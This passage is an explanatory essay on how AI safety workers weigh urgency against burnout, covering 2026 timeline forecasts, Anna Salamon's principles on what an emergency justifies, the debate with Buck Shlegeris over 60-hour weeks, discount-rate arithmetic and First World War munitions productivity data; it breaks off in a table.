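# Sustainable Urgency in AI Safety Work: The Main Proposals and How They Were Received

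## Why AI safety workers argue about pace

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Some people in the field are researchers who test models for dangerous abilities or try to give them the aims their makers intended (the alignment problem). Others are policy staff who draft rules for the companies that build the models, or campaigners who try to slow those companies down. They disagree, mostly in blog posts and on forums, about whether they should spend every waking hour on the problem or work at a pace they could sustain for a decade.

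The field is small and many of its members know each other. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the field's non-profits mostly depend on donors who worry about AI, very often donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many alignment researchers gather on LessWrong, the forum of the rationalists, a community that is interested in reasoning well and began worrying about the danger from AI early. The work is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where people may share an office, a house and friends with others in the field, so those who hear at work that time is short will probably hear it from friends and housemates too.

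Many of these people, as Williams (2026) describes them in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, expect AI systems to do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years (recursive self-improvement). They think this will quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task. They also expect superintelligence to remake the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams doubts the speed and the scale but thinks the direction is right.

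Some AI safety workers expect powerful AI soon and fear that it may not share human aims, so each month starts to look like one of the few left for useful work. When Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explained to Transformer why researchers skip academic papers, he described the mood of someone who expects AI to take off within two years: "We can’t be standing around writing." The belief also affects private life. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes wanting to enjoy things without "an unspoken countdown" and warns against pitying people who still make ten-year career plans.

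### How to read a timeline

In AI safety, a person's timelines are their beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress, or by being able to take over if it were misaligned (had aims its makers did not intend). The philosopher Toby Ord uses roughly this threshold in Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, because the arrival of such AI is likely to disrupt any plan that would produce results only afterwards. People with short timelines expect it within about five years, while those with long timelines expect it after ten or more. Ord recommends broad timelines, which give substantial probability to both.

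Such a belief is best stated as a set of probabilities over years, but in conversation people tend to name a single year, which can mean quite different things.

In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year (the mode) was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then, so his forecast made a later arrival nearly three times as likely. His median, the year by which the chance reaches one half, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The curve is lopsided because such AI could arrive only a few years before the most likely year but many decades after it.

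Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but that date alone would have been a poor basis for a plan. Ord divides the same forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. A person who prepared only for the most likely term would have prepared for the wrong one about two times in three.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many news outlets mistakenly reported it as a precise prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

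Two people who name the same year may also have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists half a dozen things that a timeline can measure, among them the creation of a system with particular abilities, its first effects on the physical world, and a visible takeover by AI. Another is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. This is probably the date that matters for anyone deciding how hard to work, and it could pass before most people noticed anything.

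### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Forecasts moved so much during 2026 that when a forecast was made matters as much as the year it names. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly since then.

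METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Anthropic, a leading AI company, had given it unusual access. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

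Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, sharply shortened the August forecast. They read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo's median for roughly that milestone was 2030 at the start of the year, so the figures in Ord's essay no longer reflect his view, though they still show how to read a distribution.

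It is hard to know how much to rely on the jump. The METR report influenced it most, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind that report because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then grew uneasy about them. His main objection is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. The report doesn't address whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that outdoes experts in every other field. People with long timelines dispute this because data from outside AI research may be slow to collect. He also distrusts estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had put the speed-up in their own work as high as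 twelvefold. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI put a similar trade to its own researchers, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which on the same assumptions implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. METR had treated the polls as very loose evidence, so this second objection weakens its report less than it weakens outside calculations that relied on the polls, including one of Tadepalli's own.

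Mowshowitz's view falls between the two camps. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much longer forecasts. It surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others between 20 April and 11 May. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75%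 chance by 2065. These dates exclude the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. Including it, the chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, and the overall median is some years later.

The panel answered six months before the METR report, and its near-term forecasts already looked slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were mostly a little too fast. This record makes forecasts of short timelines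 hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show who is right about 2040, especially if the obstacles lie outside the tasks that benchmarks measure.

### What the uncertainty does to a working life

If transformative AI is a year or two away, rest seems hard to justify. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) gives a median date of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence and concludes that most non-technical people in AI safety are working on the wrong projects. He argues that they should switch to work that could bring about a pause or much slower development within 6 to 12 months. His deadline for useful work is therefore well before his date for superintelligence.

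Three terms recur in arguments about pace. The discount rate on labour is how much less an hour of work is worth for each year it is delayed. At 20% a year, an hour of work three years from now is worth about half an hour today. Leverage is how much difference a given effort makes if a particular timeline turns out to be true. Someone who thinks that a few hundred people could decide the outcome in 2027, but that many thousands will be working on it by 2040, will see more leverage in the early case. Hedging means preparing for an outcome more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. If the discount rate is high enough, or the early years offer enough leverage, it is reasonable to conclude that one should work as hard as possible, and several informed people have reached that conclusion.

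If advanced AI is ten or twenty years off, or if nobody knows when it will arrive, exhaustion seems to be the main danger. Burnout is exhaustion, detachment from work and loss of effectiveness after long strain. More than half of a small sample reported it in 2026, but surveys often let respondents decide what the word covers. Long hours also reduce slack, the time and energy not committed to any task, which makes it harder to notice that a project has stopped making sense. They can also weaken long-term capacities, meaning the health, skills, friendships, trust and judgement that help with many problems and take years to build.

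Even the shortest forecasts leave a 35–65% chance that expert-beating AI won't arrive before 2028, so a worker with just enough reserves to last until the end of 2027 has a roughly even chance of running out too early. Many of those in the greatest hurry are also campaigning for a pause, which would lengthen the job if they won it. Mowshowitz asks that a plan not assume more time than 2027 allows, but also that it include a fallback in case the crucial events come later.

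Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suggested that if the situation in 2028 still feels basically as it did in mid-2025, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell once a price falls far enough. After November 2026, it seems less likely that 2028 will feel like 2025. The suggestion also offers little to someone who is already worn out.

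Most other proposals aim at sustainable urgency, which means treating the problem as pressing while working in a way a person can keep up for years. Some would set hours and intensity by what a person can maintain. Some plan for late arrival by putting part of the field's effort into students, books, organisations and other things that pay off only after many years. Others would keep work from intruding on sleep, days off, and time with friends and family. Some would have leaders take the danger seriously without spreading alarm.

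## Anna Salamon's test for what an emergency justifies

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon (2022) suggested that what people should give up for an emergency depends on how long it will last and how well anyone knows what to do about it. Various people had told her that they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because of AI. She thought calling AI an emergency was somewhat justified, and wanted people who acted on that view to do so "sanely and not confusedly".

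Salamon had lived this way herself. She recalls in *What's going on at CFAR?* (Salamon, 2025) that she began working on AI risk in 2008, when perhaps twenty people in the field did the equivalent of five full-time jobs. From 2012 to 2020 she worked on the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning techniques at multi-day workshops and drew some attendees into AI safety. She writes that she was scared about AI risk all the time.

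Salamon posted the essay on LessWrong on 18 July 2022. Over the previous six months, people had shifted towards thinking that powerful AI would come soon and would very probably be bad, according to Ruby, who picked the essay out for the site's readers. Salamon described it as a mixture of straightforward reasoning and personal opinions that were hard to justify. The reasoning is mostly in her two principles, one about time and one about knowledge.

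### The two principles

How long an emergency will last determines what a person can sensibly sacrifice to deal with it. Salamon lists several ways to get more done on one narrow task at the expense of later: skipping meals, sleep or leisure, neglecting housework and exercise, running up credit card debt, and calling in favours from friends. If the problem will be over in five hours, staying up all night may be worthwhile. It is probably a mistake for someone who wants to do as much as possible over the next year, since that year includes the tired days that follow. She adds that each resource has its own timescale, though she doesn't work them out. Missed sleep does harm the next day, whereas a neglected friendship or a growing debt may not hurt for months. A crisis can therefore last too long to justify skipping sleep but be short enough to justify skipping parties.

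Some commenters thought that human biology makes long emergencies especially hard to handle. Noosphere89 wrote that stress reactions evolved for dangers that lasted days at most, and do harm when the danger goes on for years. Kaj Sotala doubted that the dangers were so short, because a famine or a power struggle within a tribe could last much longer. Valentine thought it was a mistake to use the reaction at all for anything so slow, just as nobody walks across the country to visit a friend even though walking comes naturally. None of them cited research. The timescale principle would hold even if they were all wrong, because it also applies to credit cards.

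Her other principle concerns what she calls a map, an accurate model of how to change the thing that matters. Salamon observes that when people feel free, many of them read odd books, try new crafts, improve their homes and make friends, which tends to make them more capable in general. If they know exactly how to deal with an emergency, it may be worth giving up some of that general capacity to deal with it faster. If they don't know, they should mostly keep it, even when the emergency is very important and time is short, because general capacities are then more likely to turn out useful than whatever they would gain by giving them up.

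Salamon gives no numbers, but some invented ones show what this depends on. Suppose a researcher who works flat out produces two units of work on her current project, which count only if the project turns out to be the right one. At a normal pace she produces one unit, but keeps enough curiosity and energy to notice a mistake and switch to the right project in time. Working flat out is better only if her current project has more than a 50% chance of being right. If she would find the right project only half the time, the threshold falls to a third. If there is no time to change projects, working flat out is better whatever the chance that her project is right.

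### A fire, a mortgage and AI

A house fire is easy to judge on both counts. It will be over within hours, and people know to get everyone out and call the fire brigade. Someone who drops everything for it misses a meal and loses an evening. Salamon doesn't apply her principles to a fire, but in the comments she guesses that firefighters find it steadying to calculate whom to rescue, because they can reason about cause and effect.

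Salamon's own example is a mortgage. A homeowner knows that she will lose her home unless she pays, and that money will prevent it. If keeping the home is important to her, it may make sense to work over-long hours at a mind-numbing job "that leaves you stupid", because she gives up general capacity for something definite. If the payments continue for months, she should probably still sleep, since she has to keep working until the last one, but her reading and hobbies can wait.

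AI risk resembles neither case. Salamon called herself pretty ignorant about the timescale, and she would not have been too surprised if the most dangerous period were only a couple of years away or more than thirty. She also thought the field's understanding of the situation was inaccurate. For all she knew, most people burning themselves out on a particular path would contribute at least as much by building general capacities instead, even over five years. She still wanted people to do the obvious alignment experiments, if anyone knew what those were, as long as they could do them without exhausting themselves.

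Salamon says that her conclusion depends more on poor maps, meaning poor knowledge of what would make AI safe, than on timescales. That makes sense, because her range ran from two years to more than thirty. The timescale principle permits a good deal of sacrifice at the short end of that range and almost none at the long end, so it doesn't settle much alone. If nobody knows what would make AI safe, sacrifice is a poor choice at either end. The much shorter forecasts of November 2026 therefore don't refute her, because they bear on the premise that matters less to her argument. Better knowledge of what to do would be a more serious challenge.

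Someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive in two years should still sleep, eat and exercise, because exhaustion will affect her well before then. She can neglect things that would hurt only later, such as her pension, but she also needs to know what she would gain by it. Jurkovic, whose deadline is even shorter, would use the time to work towards a pause or a slowdown. On Salamon's principles, we should ask him whether that work has a good chance of succeeding. Someone who shares his deadline but has no plan she trusts should mostly keep her general capacities intact.

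The deadline probably matters more than Salamon's remark suggests. General capacities help only if there is time to use them, and some of those she recommends, such as deep scientific knowledge, take years to build. In the invented example, the researcher who cannot change projects in time has no use for her reserves. Salamon conceded something similar when she told Buck Shlegeris that obsessive work would probably produce more if everything depended on one engineering project and each person worked on it for only a year or two.

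She does not argue in any detail that the maps are poor, only that they seem so to her. Three years later, in *Ethical Design Patterns* (Salamon, 2025), she went further and wrote that efforts to reduce existential risk from AI seem to have backfired fairly often. She grouped them with political assassinations and price controls, where it is hard to predict even whether an action will help or harm. She gives no tally of the failures, so this too is mostly her judgement. If she is right, the invented sum above overstates the value of hurrying. It treats work on the wrong project as wasted, but some of that work may do damage, and someone who works twice as hard on a harmful project does twice the damage.

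### Waking up and running down

Salamon had heard that a brush with death sometimes puts people suddenly in touch with what matters to them. Her sources were one friend who had had cancer and written accounts by strangers, and she wasn't sure how common the experience was. She also suspected, without much confidence, that some people are drawn to AI risk because they hope it will do the same for them and free them from habits and supposed obligations they picked up by accident.

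If it works, the person's general capacities grow. She might find courage, face small conflicts, or make friends now because there may be no later chance. A researcher might drop a project whose results feel predictable for one that could teach her something new. Salamon considers this almost the opposite of borrowing from the future, although people doing either would give the same reason for the change.

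Salamon thinks an observer can tell someone who has woken up from someone who is running herself down. Someone who has woken up keeps her house the way she likes it, exercises, reads and rests in ways that help her understand the world, and is unusually willing to see through comfortable excuses. Someone who is running herself down may live on stimulants in a house no one would want to live in, say she has no time for exercise or textbooks, and seem to lack the spare energy to be fully interested in anything new.

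These signs are useful because people can check them without settling any question about AI. But they come from Salamon's impressions of the people around her, and illness or a new baby could produce several of the bad ones. People also can't tell from them whether the borrowing is a mistake, because someone in the last week of a well-understood crisis might show the same bad signs and be right to carry on.

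Salamon then lists what she would like the AI safety community to have as AI approaches, and much of the list concerns character and trust. She wants people to be able to rely on one another's words and to have practice seeing each other get things right and wrong in many fields. She wants them to have the integrity to think clearly, stay honest and act on their priorities even when hurt or afraid. She also includes "spiritual health", meaning the ability to love, laugh, hope and form deep friendships.

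Other items resemble a curriculum: science of many kinds, engineering, an understanding of the wider culture, and practice at finishing projects, especially in groups. The projects needn't concern AI. Films, books, buildings, software and political experiments all count, because the skills carry over. She notes that two items conflict. She would like more time, with AI and chip manufacture less advanced than they might otherwise be, but she would also like more skill in machine learning, which could use up that time.

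Salamon objects to very long hours that dull a person's ability to notice new things or respond to later challenges. She is glad when people push their limits on work that excites them, but admits that this can blur into the overwork she opposes.

### Why messages of emergency spread

Salamon cut one argument from the essay because she trusted it less than the rest, and posted it as the first comment. It concerns memetics, the study of how ideas spread by being copied. On Twitter and in conversations with Lyft drivers, she kept coming across claims that there was an emergency, mostly about things other than AI. She suspected that these claims were common partly because of the form of the message. Whether or not the emergency is real, a message will spread more if it tells people to give up some leisure today and to pass the message on even if their friends find it annoying.

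Salamon argues that people generally decide badly when rushed, and she had heard that rushing people is a classic trick of con artists. A weak argument can therefore spread widely if it makes people feel too rushed to check it. She also points out that "X is in a bad way" is always at least as likely as "X is in a bad way, and you should exhaust yourself on this particular remedy", since the longer claim includes the shorter one and adds to it.

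Salamon recommends treating demands for urgent action roughly the way most people already treat requests for money. She suggests getting into a slow, reflective state before accepting one, or at least going back afterwards to check a few of the things that seemed urgent. She cautions that none of this shows any particular emergency to be false. Finding out whether AI is dangerous requires looking at the arguments about AI.

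The caveat limits the argument, but the argument is still useful. How often someone hears an alarm depends partly on how well it spreads, so hearing it again adds less evidence than it seems to. In a field as close-knit as AI safety, people who agree that time is short may have got the idea from one another, so their agreement should count for less than their reasons.

Reassurance can spread in the same way. People enjoy hearing that they should rest, and may pass the message on without checking it. Salamon came to fear that this was happening to her own essay. From the comments, she guessed that many people had read it as a rallying cry against burnout and upvoted it to take a stand. She said she didn't want that, though she might have accidentally encouraged it. She thought "Don't burn people out" had arguably become a sacred value, and that it is hard to discuss causes and effects honestly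 around sacred values.

### Daily life and AI as one world

Her worry arose from an exchange with Rob Bensinger, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. He loved the essay and agreed with most of its advice, but thought it might belong to a class of writing he objected to. In his view, writers who want to counter burnout think attention has swung too far towards AI, so they focus on ordinary life and leave AI out. As a result, half of what he read seemed cut off from daily life, and the other half from the part of his life that would come after powerful AI.

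Bensinger saw no conflict between ordinary life plans and concern about AI, since a parent who saves for a child's college education should also want to lower the chance that AI kills the child first. He disliked essays that associate not worrying with pleasant words such as "healthy" and "grounded" instead of arguing for it. He also thought that many people need to hear something closer to the opposite: that they ask too little of themselves, are less fragile than they think, and don't need to sort out all their personal problems before doing something useful.

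Salamon replied that she wasn't looking for a balance between work and comfort. She wrote that weighing one thing against another makes sense only in a short crisis that people understand reasonably well. In other situations, she would rather watch which actions and states of mind add to people's abilities over the long run. She agreed that many people underestimate themselves and too rarely try hard or frightening things, and thought that these were often the same people who burn themselves out.

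Salamon agreed that there is only one world, not two, but doubted that people feel this. Someone may say that a plan will help with AI safety, and think she ought to believe it, while some deeper part of her expects nothing from it. Salamon was therefore nervous when people put off love or children until after superhuman AI arrives, partly because of what had happened when she postponed having a child. Bensinger moved towards her view on children, and by the end he conceded that her essay might not be an example of what he was complaining about.

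Another commenter, "cat from /dev/null", objected to Bensinger's college example. The commenter reasoned that a top American college costs about $50,000 a year more than a state one, or $200,000 over four years, and might be at least 10% better for a child who can get in. Plenty of people would pay $200,000 to cut the risk from AI by 10%, but nobody is offering that, so a parent's money helps the child far more when spent on the child. Bensinger answered that a good outcome from AI was in his own interest and his children's, and that letting AI kill him would be the real self-sacrifice. His answer shows that the stakes are personal, but it doesn't address the objection that one family's money or effort can do little to change the outcome.

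### Whether a hobby beats another hour of work

In the same discussion, Salamon said it had bothered her for five years or more that effective altruists had too few serious hobbies, and that many told her they could no longer enjoy an idle Saturday at the beach with friends. They had set days aside for it but found they couldn't get into the mood. In about 2008, she and some others had tried to imagine what success at drawing people into AI safety would look like. By 2022, she said, funding had matched her highest hopes, and the number of people who cared had reached the level she had then called pretty good. She had also hoped these people would be broad and varied, making films and doing many kinds of science while they watched for clues about AI, but the field was doing less well on that count.

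The commenter steven0461 replied that people weren't interesting in these ways because they thought the costs exceeded the benefits, and that if Salamon disagreed, she should give them reasons. He asked by what causal path an hour spent on Egyptology, motorcycle repair or fan fiction would be worth more than another hour of thinking about AI risk, since it wasn't enough for the hobby to have some expected use. He added that Salamon hadn't seemed very interested in building such an argument, and that he couldn't see why it wasn't at the top of her list.

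Salamon didn't reply to steven0461 in that thread, but Vladimir Nesov did. He distinguished the values of a civilisation from those of individual people, arguing that a civilisation has to see clearly what is coming, but that it is healthy for individuals to live partly in smaller worlds of their own if they prefer. That is a reason to think hobbies are good in themselves, but it doesn't answer steven0461's question, which was what hobbies do for AI safety.

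The map principle provides part of an answer. If nobody knows what to do, another hour on the current plan may be worth very little, and time away may make it easier to notice that the plan is wrong. But a bad map might also be a reason to work on the map. TekhneMakre argued in another comment that people who face a deadline and don't know what to do may need to get better at philosophy, because that is how they would discover new ways to have an effect, and that the philosophy that happens by itself might be too slow. Doing that philosophy would still be working on the problem. Salamon's principles count against narrow, exhausting work on a doubtful plan, but they don't establish that Egyptology is better than thinking hard about what the plan should be.

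Ben Pace doubted that people would use their free hours as Salamon imagined. She had contrasted building general capacities with using them for a narrow aim, but he thought most of daily life does neither. In his view, people text their friends, watch YouTube and host parties for momentary happiness or to raise their standing, and only a small part of the day goes to what he would call capacity-building. If so, someone who works fewer hours may be happier but may gain little that would help with AI.

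### How much rests on observation

Salamon based her claim that AI safety work makes people lose their hobbies and interests on conversations. Asked for numbers, she could easily think of five people who had told her something like this without prompting. She suspected the same was true of about 20 more, but warned that this involved guesswork and that she might have suggested the idea to some of them. She thought two of the five had a better chance than most of reducing AI risk. She had no count of people who had taken up the same work and kept their hobbies.

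Even where the loss is real, its cause is unclear. Laura B, another commenter, asked whether people in a group prone to depression would have neglected themselves whatever they worked on. Salamon agreed that someone should try to find out. The cases of burnout that Pace could think of came from bad working conditions, with heavy pressure and little power or support, or from empty promises of community. Salamon replied that she had sometimes heard people excuse bad conditions by saying that AI risk was an emergency and managers had no time to improve them. In that case, belief in an emergency would harm workers through their employers, and a worker who slept well and kept up her hobbies could still burn out.

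Salamon thinks that people who put aside their deepest personal goals, such as love and children, damage their capacity to care about anything, including AI. She calls this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify, and bases it on her own experience, what she has seen in others, and her general picture of how minds work. It may well be true of some people, but Bensinger said he didn't feel he was giving anything up by not having children.

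She later proposed a mechanism for burnout in *Ayn Rand's model of "living money"; and an upside of burnout* (Salamon, 2024). In her model, the part of the mind that makes plans has a limited budget of trust with the rest of the mind. It spends some whenever it makes a person do something unpleasant, such as going on a string of disappointing first dates, and earns back more than it spent if the dates lead to a good relationship. If too many of these efforts fail, the budget runs out and the person can no longer make herself do things. Salamon calls this a toy model, oversimplified and anecdotal. It would explain why AI safety work wears people out, since many efforts there can't show results for years, if ever. It also predicts that shorter hours alone won't cure burnout in someone who has stopped believing in the work.

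### Later use of the argument

In LessWrong's annual review, users reconsider the posts of an earlier year. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (LessWrong, 2024), 168 of the 5,330 posts published in 2022 reached the final vote, and Salamon's essay came 38th. Pace gave it nine points, the mark for posts a voter considers extremely important. He wrote in his review that it had made him notice how much he liked emergencies. In a fire, he said, every move is forced and nobody has to take responsibility for harder choices. The comment about how such messages spread had also made him substantially lower his estimate of how many real emergencies there are.

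Other writers have continued to link to the essay, including the compiler of a 2023 list of mental health resources for people who work on alignment. In *A simple argument for trying less hard* (June 2026), Elias Schmied named it as one of the closest precedents for his own argument, though he thinks its uncertainty about what to do comes from the belief that alignment is very hard. Salamon's *Ethical Design Patterns* lists four recent advances in how people think about AI risk, including the idea that people should often do good, normal human things while caring about it.

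By the end of 2025 she had also turned her experience into a rule for an organisation. CFAR had started running workshops again, and in *What's going on at CFAR?* she described what had gone wrong before. Between 2012 and 2020 many of the staff worked 60 hours a week or more. She had judged workshop guests mainly by whether they might do AI safety work, give money or help to spread the movement's culture. Some had skills or ways of doing research that could have broadened her thinking, but she was too tired to notice or care. This is perhaps her best reply to steven0461, though it came three years later and relies on her own memory of her mistakes, because it describes one way that constant work on AI risk made her worse at it.

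Salamon's new rule is that CFAR should make no large sacrifices without a feedback loop, meaning that whoever makes a sacrifice must have good reason to expect a benefit and be able to check whether it arrives. This is stricter than anything in the 2022 essay, where a good enough understanding of the situation could justify a sacrifice. Staff should no longer make large sacrifices for distant effects they can't observe, such as effects on the world after powerful AI. Instructors work very part-time, and CFAR pays them by the hour. If CFAR can't find a way to keep to the rule, she plans to close it.

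## Working hours and rest: the dispute over the 60-hour week

Salamon wrote that people burned out more often than she thought best for reducing AI risk. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs experiments on AI safety, asked her what rate of burnout would be best. He suggested that it might be high, though he stressed that he was very unsure.

Shlegeris was thinking of people whom an organisation would hire if they could work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they worked 35. Such a person might try the 60-hour week, find that she couldn't sustain it, and give up alignment work for good. He thought trying could still maximise expected value. A steep discount rate on labour strengthens the case, and he suggested the rate might be steep because an hour of work will matter less later if many more people want to work on alignment then.

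Shlegeris's example is far from a recommendation that everyone work 60 hours a week. Someone who could do the job in 35 hours would risk trading a long career for a short one by working 60. The person in the example has less to lose, because she couldn't have got the job at 35 hours.

Salamon thanked him for saying something that might be unpopular, but disagreed. She doubted that missing out on one job meant contributing nothing. She argued that an organisation that turned this person down would hire the next candidate, so it would lose only the difference between the two. Many projects were also short of management, and an extra employee just above the hiring bar would take up managers' time. The person could still take an interest in the problem from somewhere else, without losing their curiosity.

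She also thought it unwise to discount future work steeply. The field was growing, but not wildly, and people who were young or new to it could reasonably hope to be more productive in two years than they were now. An organisation would also want veterans who knew how it worked. In 2009 Salamon had discounted her own future work in this way, telling herself that she needed to work hard for only five years, perhaps ten, and could therefore cut corners. After that, she assumed, she would be a negligible part of the effort. Thirteen years later she did not think her part had become negligible.

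Her other objection was that the field understood its problems poorly, so it needed people who would notice when a project no longer made sense and backtrack even if it embarrassed them. In most cases she expected more of this from people who averaged 35 hours a week than from people who averaged 60. She made an exception for short sprints, and was happy for people to try long hours for a while to see how it went. Her view was a guess from experience, and neither she nor Shlegeris offered data.

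Salamon conceded that obsessive hours would work best if everything depended on one engineering project and either AI or a large number of new recruits would arrive in two years. Even then, she would have kept holidays and sabbaths, because without them she expected many people to work hard at "dumb subtasks". She also did not think a 35-hour week was healthy in itself. In a real emergency, people might manage to stop at 35 hours only by numbing themselves to how much the work mattered, and she thought that would damage the work too.

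Nisan, another commenter, thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job just to find out whether one burns out. Nisan recommended trying many jobs and teams to find one where 60 hours is bearable, noticing which parts of a job drain energy, and getting more done per hour. Sébastien Larivée, also a commenter, argued that insight doesn't seem to depend much on hours, and gave the mathematician June Huh as an extreme example. One mathematician is weak evidence, but if alignment needs insights more than labour, counting hours misses much of what matters. Shlegeris told Salamon that he agreed with a good part of her reply.

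### When the steady worker catches up

Neither of them put numbers on the disagreement, but a hypothetical example shows how much depends on the discount rate. Suppose every hour of work produces the same amount, and one researcher works 60 hours a week for a year and a half, burns out and never returns, while a colleague works 35 hours a week and stays. If later hours count as much as early ones, the colleague catches up about 2.6 years after they both started and is ahead from then on.

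If the value of an hour falls over time at a continuous discount rate *r*, an hour of work *t* years from now is worth e^(−*rt*) of an hour today. The researcher who quits has produced 60(1 − e^(−1.5*r*))/*r* in total, and the one who has stayed for *T* years has produced 35(1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*. At a rate of 50% a year, an hour loses about 39% of its value in the first year, and the steady worker needs about 4.7 years to catch up. Above about 58% a year, the steady worker never catches up, because even an endless career of 35-hour weeks adds up to less than the other researcher's 18 months of 60-hour weeks.

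A rate of 58% is high, since it halves the value of an hour about every 14 months. This could happen if the field doubled in size that often and each person mattered half as much each time. Salamon's answer that the field wasn't growing at a crazy rate was reasonable for new recruits.

Growing skill offsets the discount. If each researcher's output per hour rises by 20% a year, a discount rate of 50% behaves like one of 30%, and the steady worker catches up after about 3.2 years instead of 4.7. If skill grew as fast as the discount, the catch-up time would return to 2.6 years. These figures assume that people learn at the same speed whatever their hours. Someone who works 60 hours gets more practice each week and may learn faster, but the field loses her skill when she quits.

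The chance that AI arrives early acts like an extra discount on future work, because work planned for 2030 may be worth nothing if transformative AI arrives in 2028. This part of the argument has changed most since 2022, when Salamon thought AI was probably more than five years away. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of expert-beating AI before 2028, which implies a discount rate of roughly 40% to 90% a year if the risk continues at the same pace. The crossover discount rate of 58% corresponds to a chance of about 49%, close to the middle of that range. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AI much later, which implies a rate of about 2% a year.

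So two people who agree about burnout, skill and everything else could still disagree about the 60-hour week because they believe different forecasts. The higher rates are probably too high, because some work will keep its value after such AI arrives, and if 2027 passes without it, the risk in later years may well be lower.

The example also treats burnout as certain and permanent, which biases it against the 60-hour week. Shlegeris described a gamble that might succeed. Suppose the researcher has some chance of keeping up 60 hours for ten years, and otherwise quits after 18 months. With no discount, the gamble beats ten years at 35 hours only if that chance is above 51%. At a discount rate of 50%, a chance of about 11% is enough. If burnout is certain but she returns at 35 hours a week within a year, her colleague never catches up, even with no discount.

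### What munitions workers produced

So far, each hour of work has been treated as equally productive, however many came before it in the week. Figures from Britain's munitions factories during the First World War provide a kind of test of this assumption. The government suspended its limits on working hours in 1914, and men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. In 1915 the new Ministry of Munitions set up a committee on workers' health, which sent investigators to find out how output varied with hours. Pencavel (2014) reanalysed their figures in *The Productivity of Working Hours*.

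His main data are 122 weekly observations, made over about a year, of four groups of workers in one large Midlands factory: about 100 women and 56 men who did the heavier work, and 40 women and 15 youths who did light work. Average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week because of the army's changing demands, holidays, illness and shortages of material. Most of the workers earned piece rates, so the factory already recorded what they made, and they didn't know anyone would study the records.

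Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers made about as much in a 56-hour week as in a 70-hour one.

That is a good argument against 70 hours, but it does little harm to Shlegeris's case. On the curve that Pencavel fitted, 60 hours produce about 1.6 times as much as 35, compared with 1.7 times if output were strictly proportional. The sixtieth hour adds only about a fifth as much as an ordinary one, but the week as a whole still produces far more. Here is the invented example again, with the number of years the 35-hour worker needs to catch up:

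| Discount rate a year | Output proportional to hours | Output on the munitions curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
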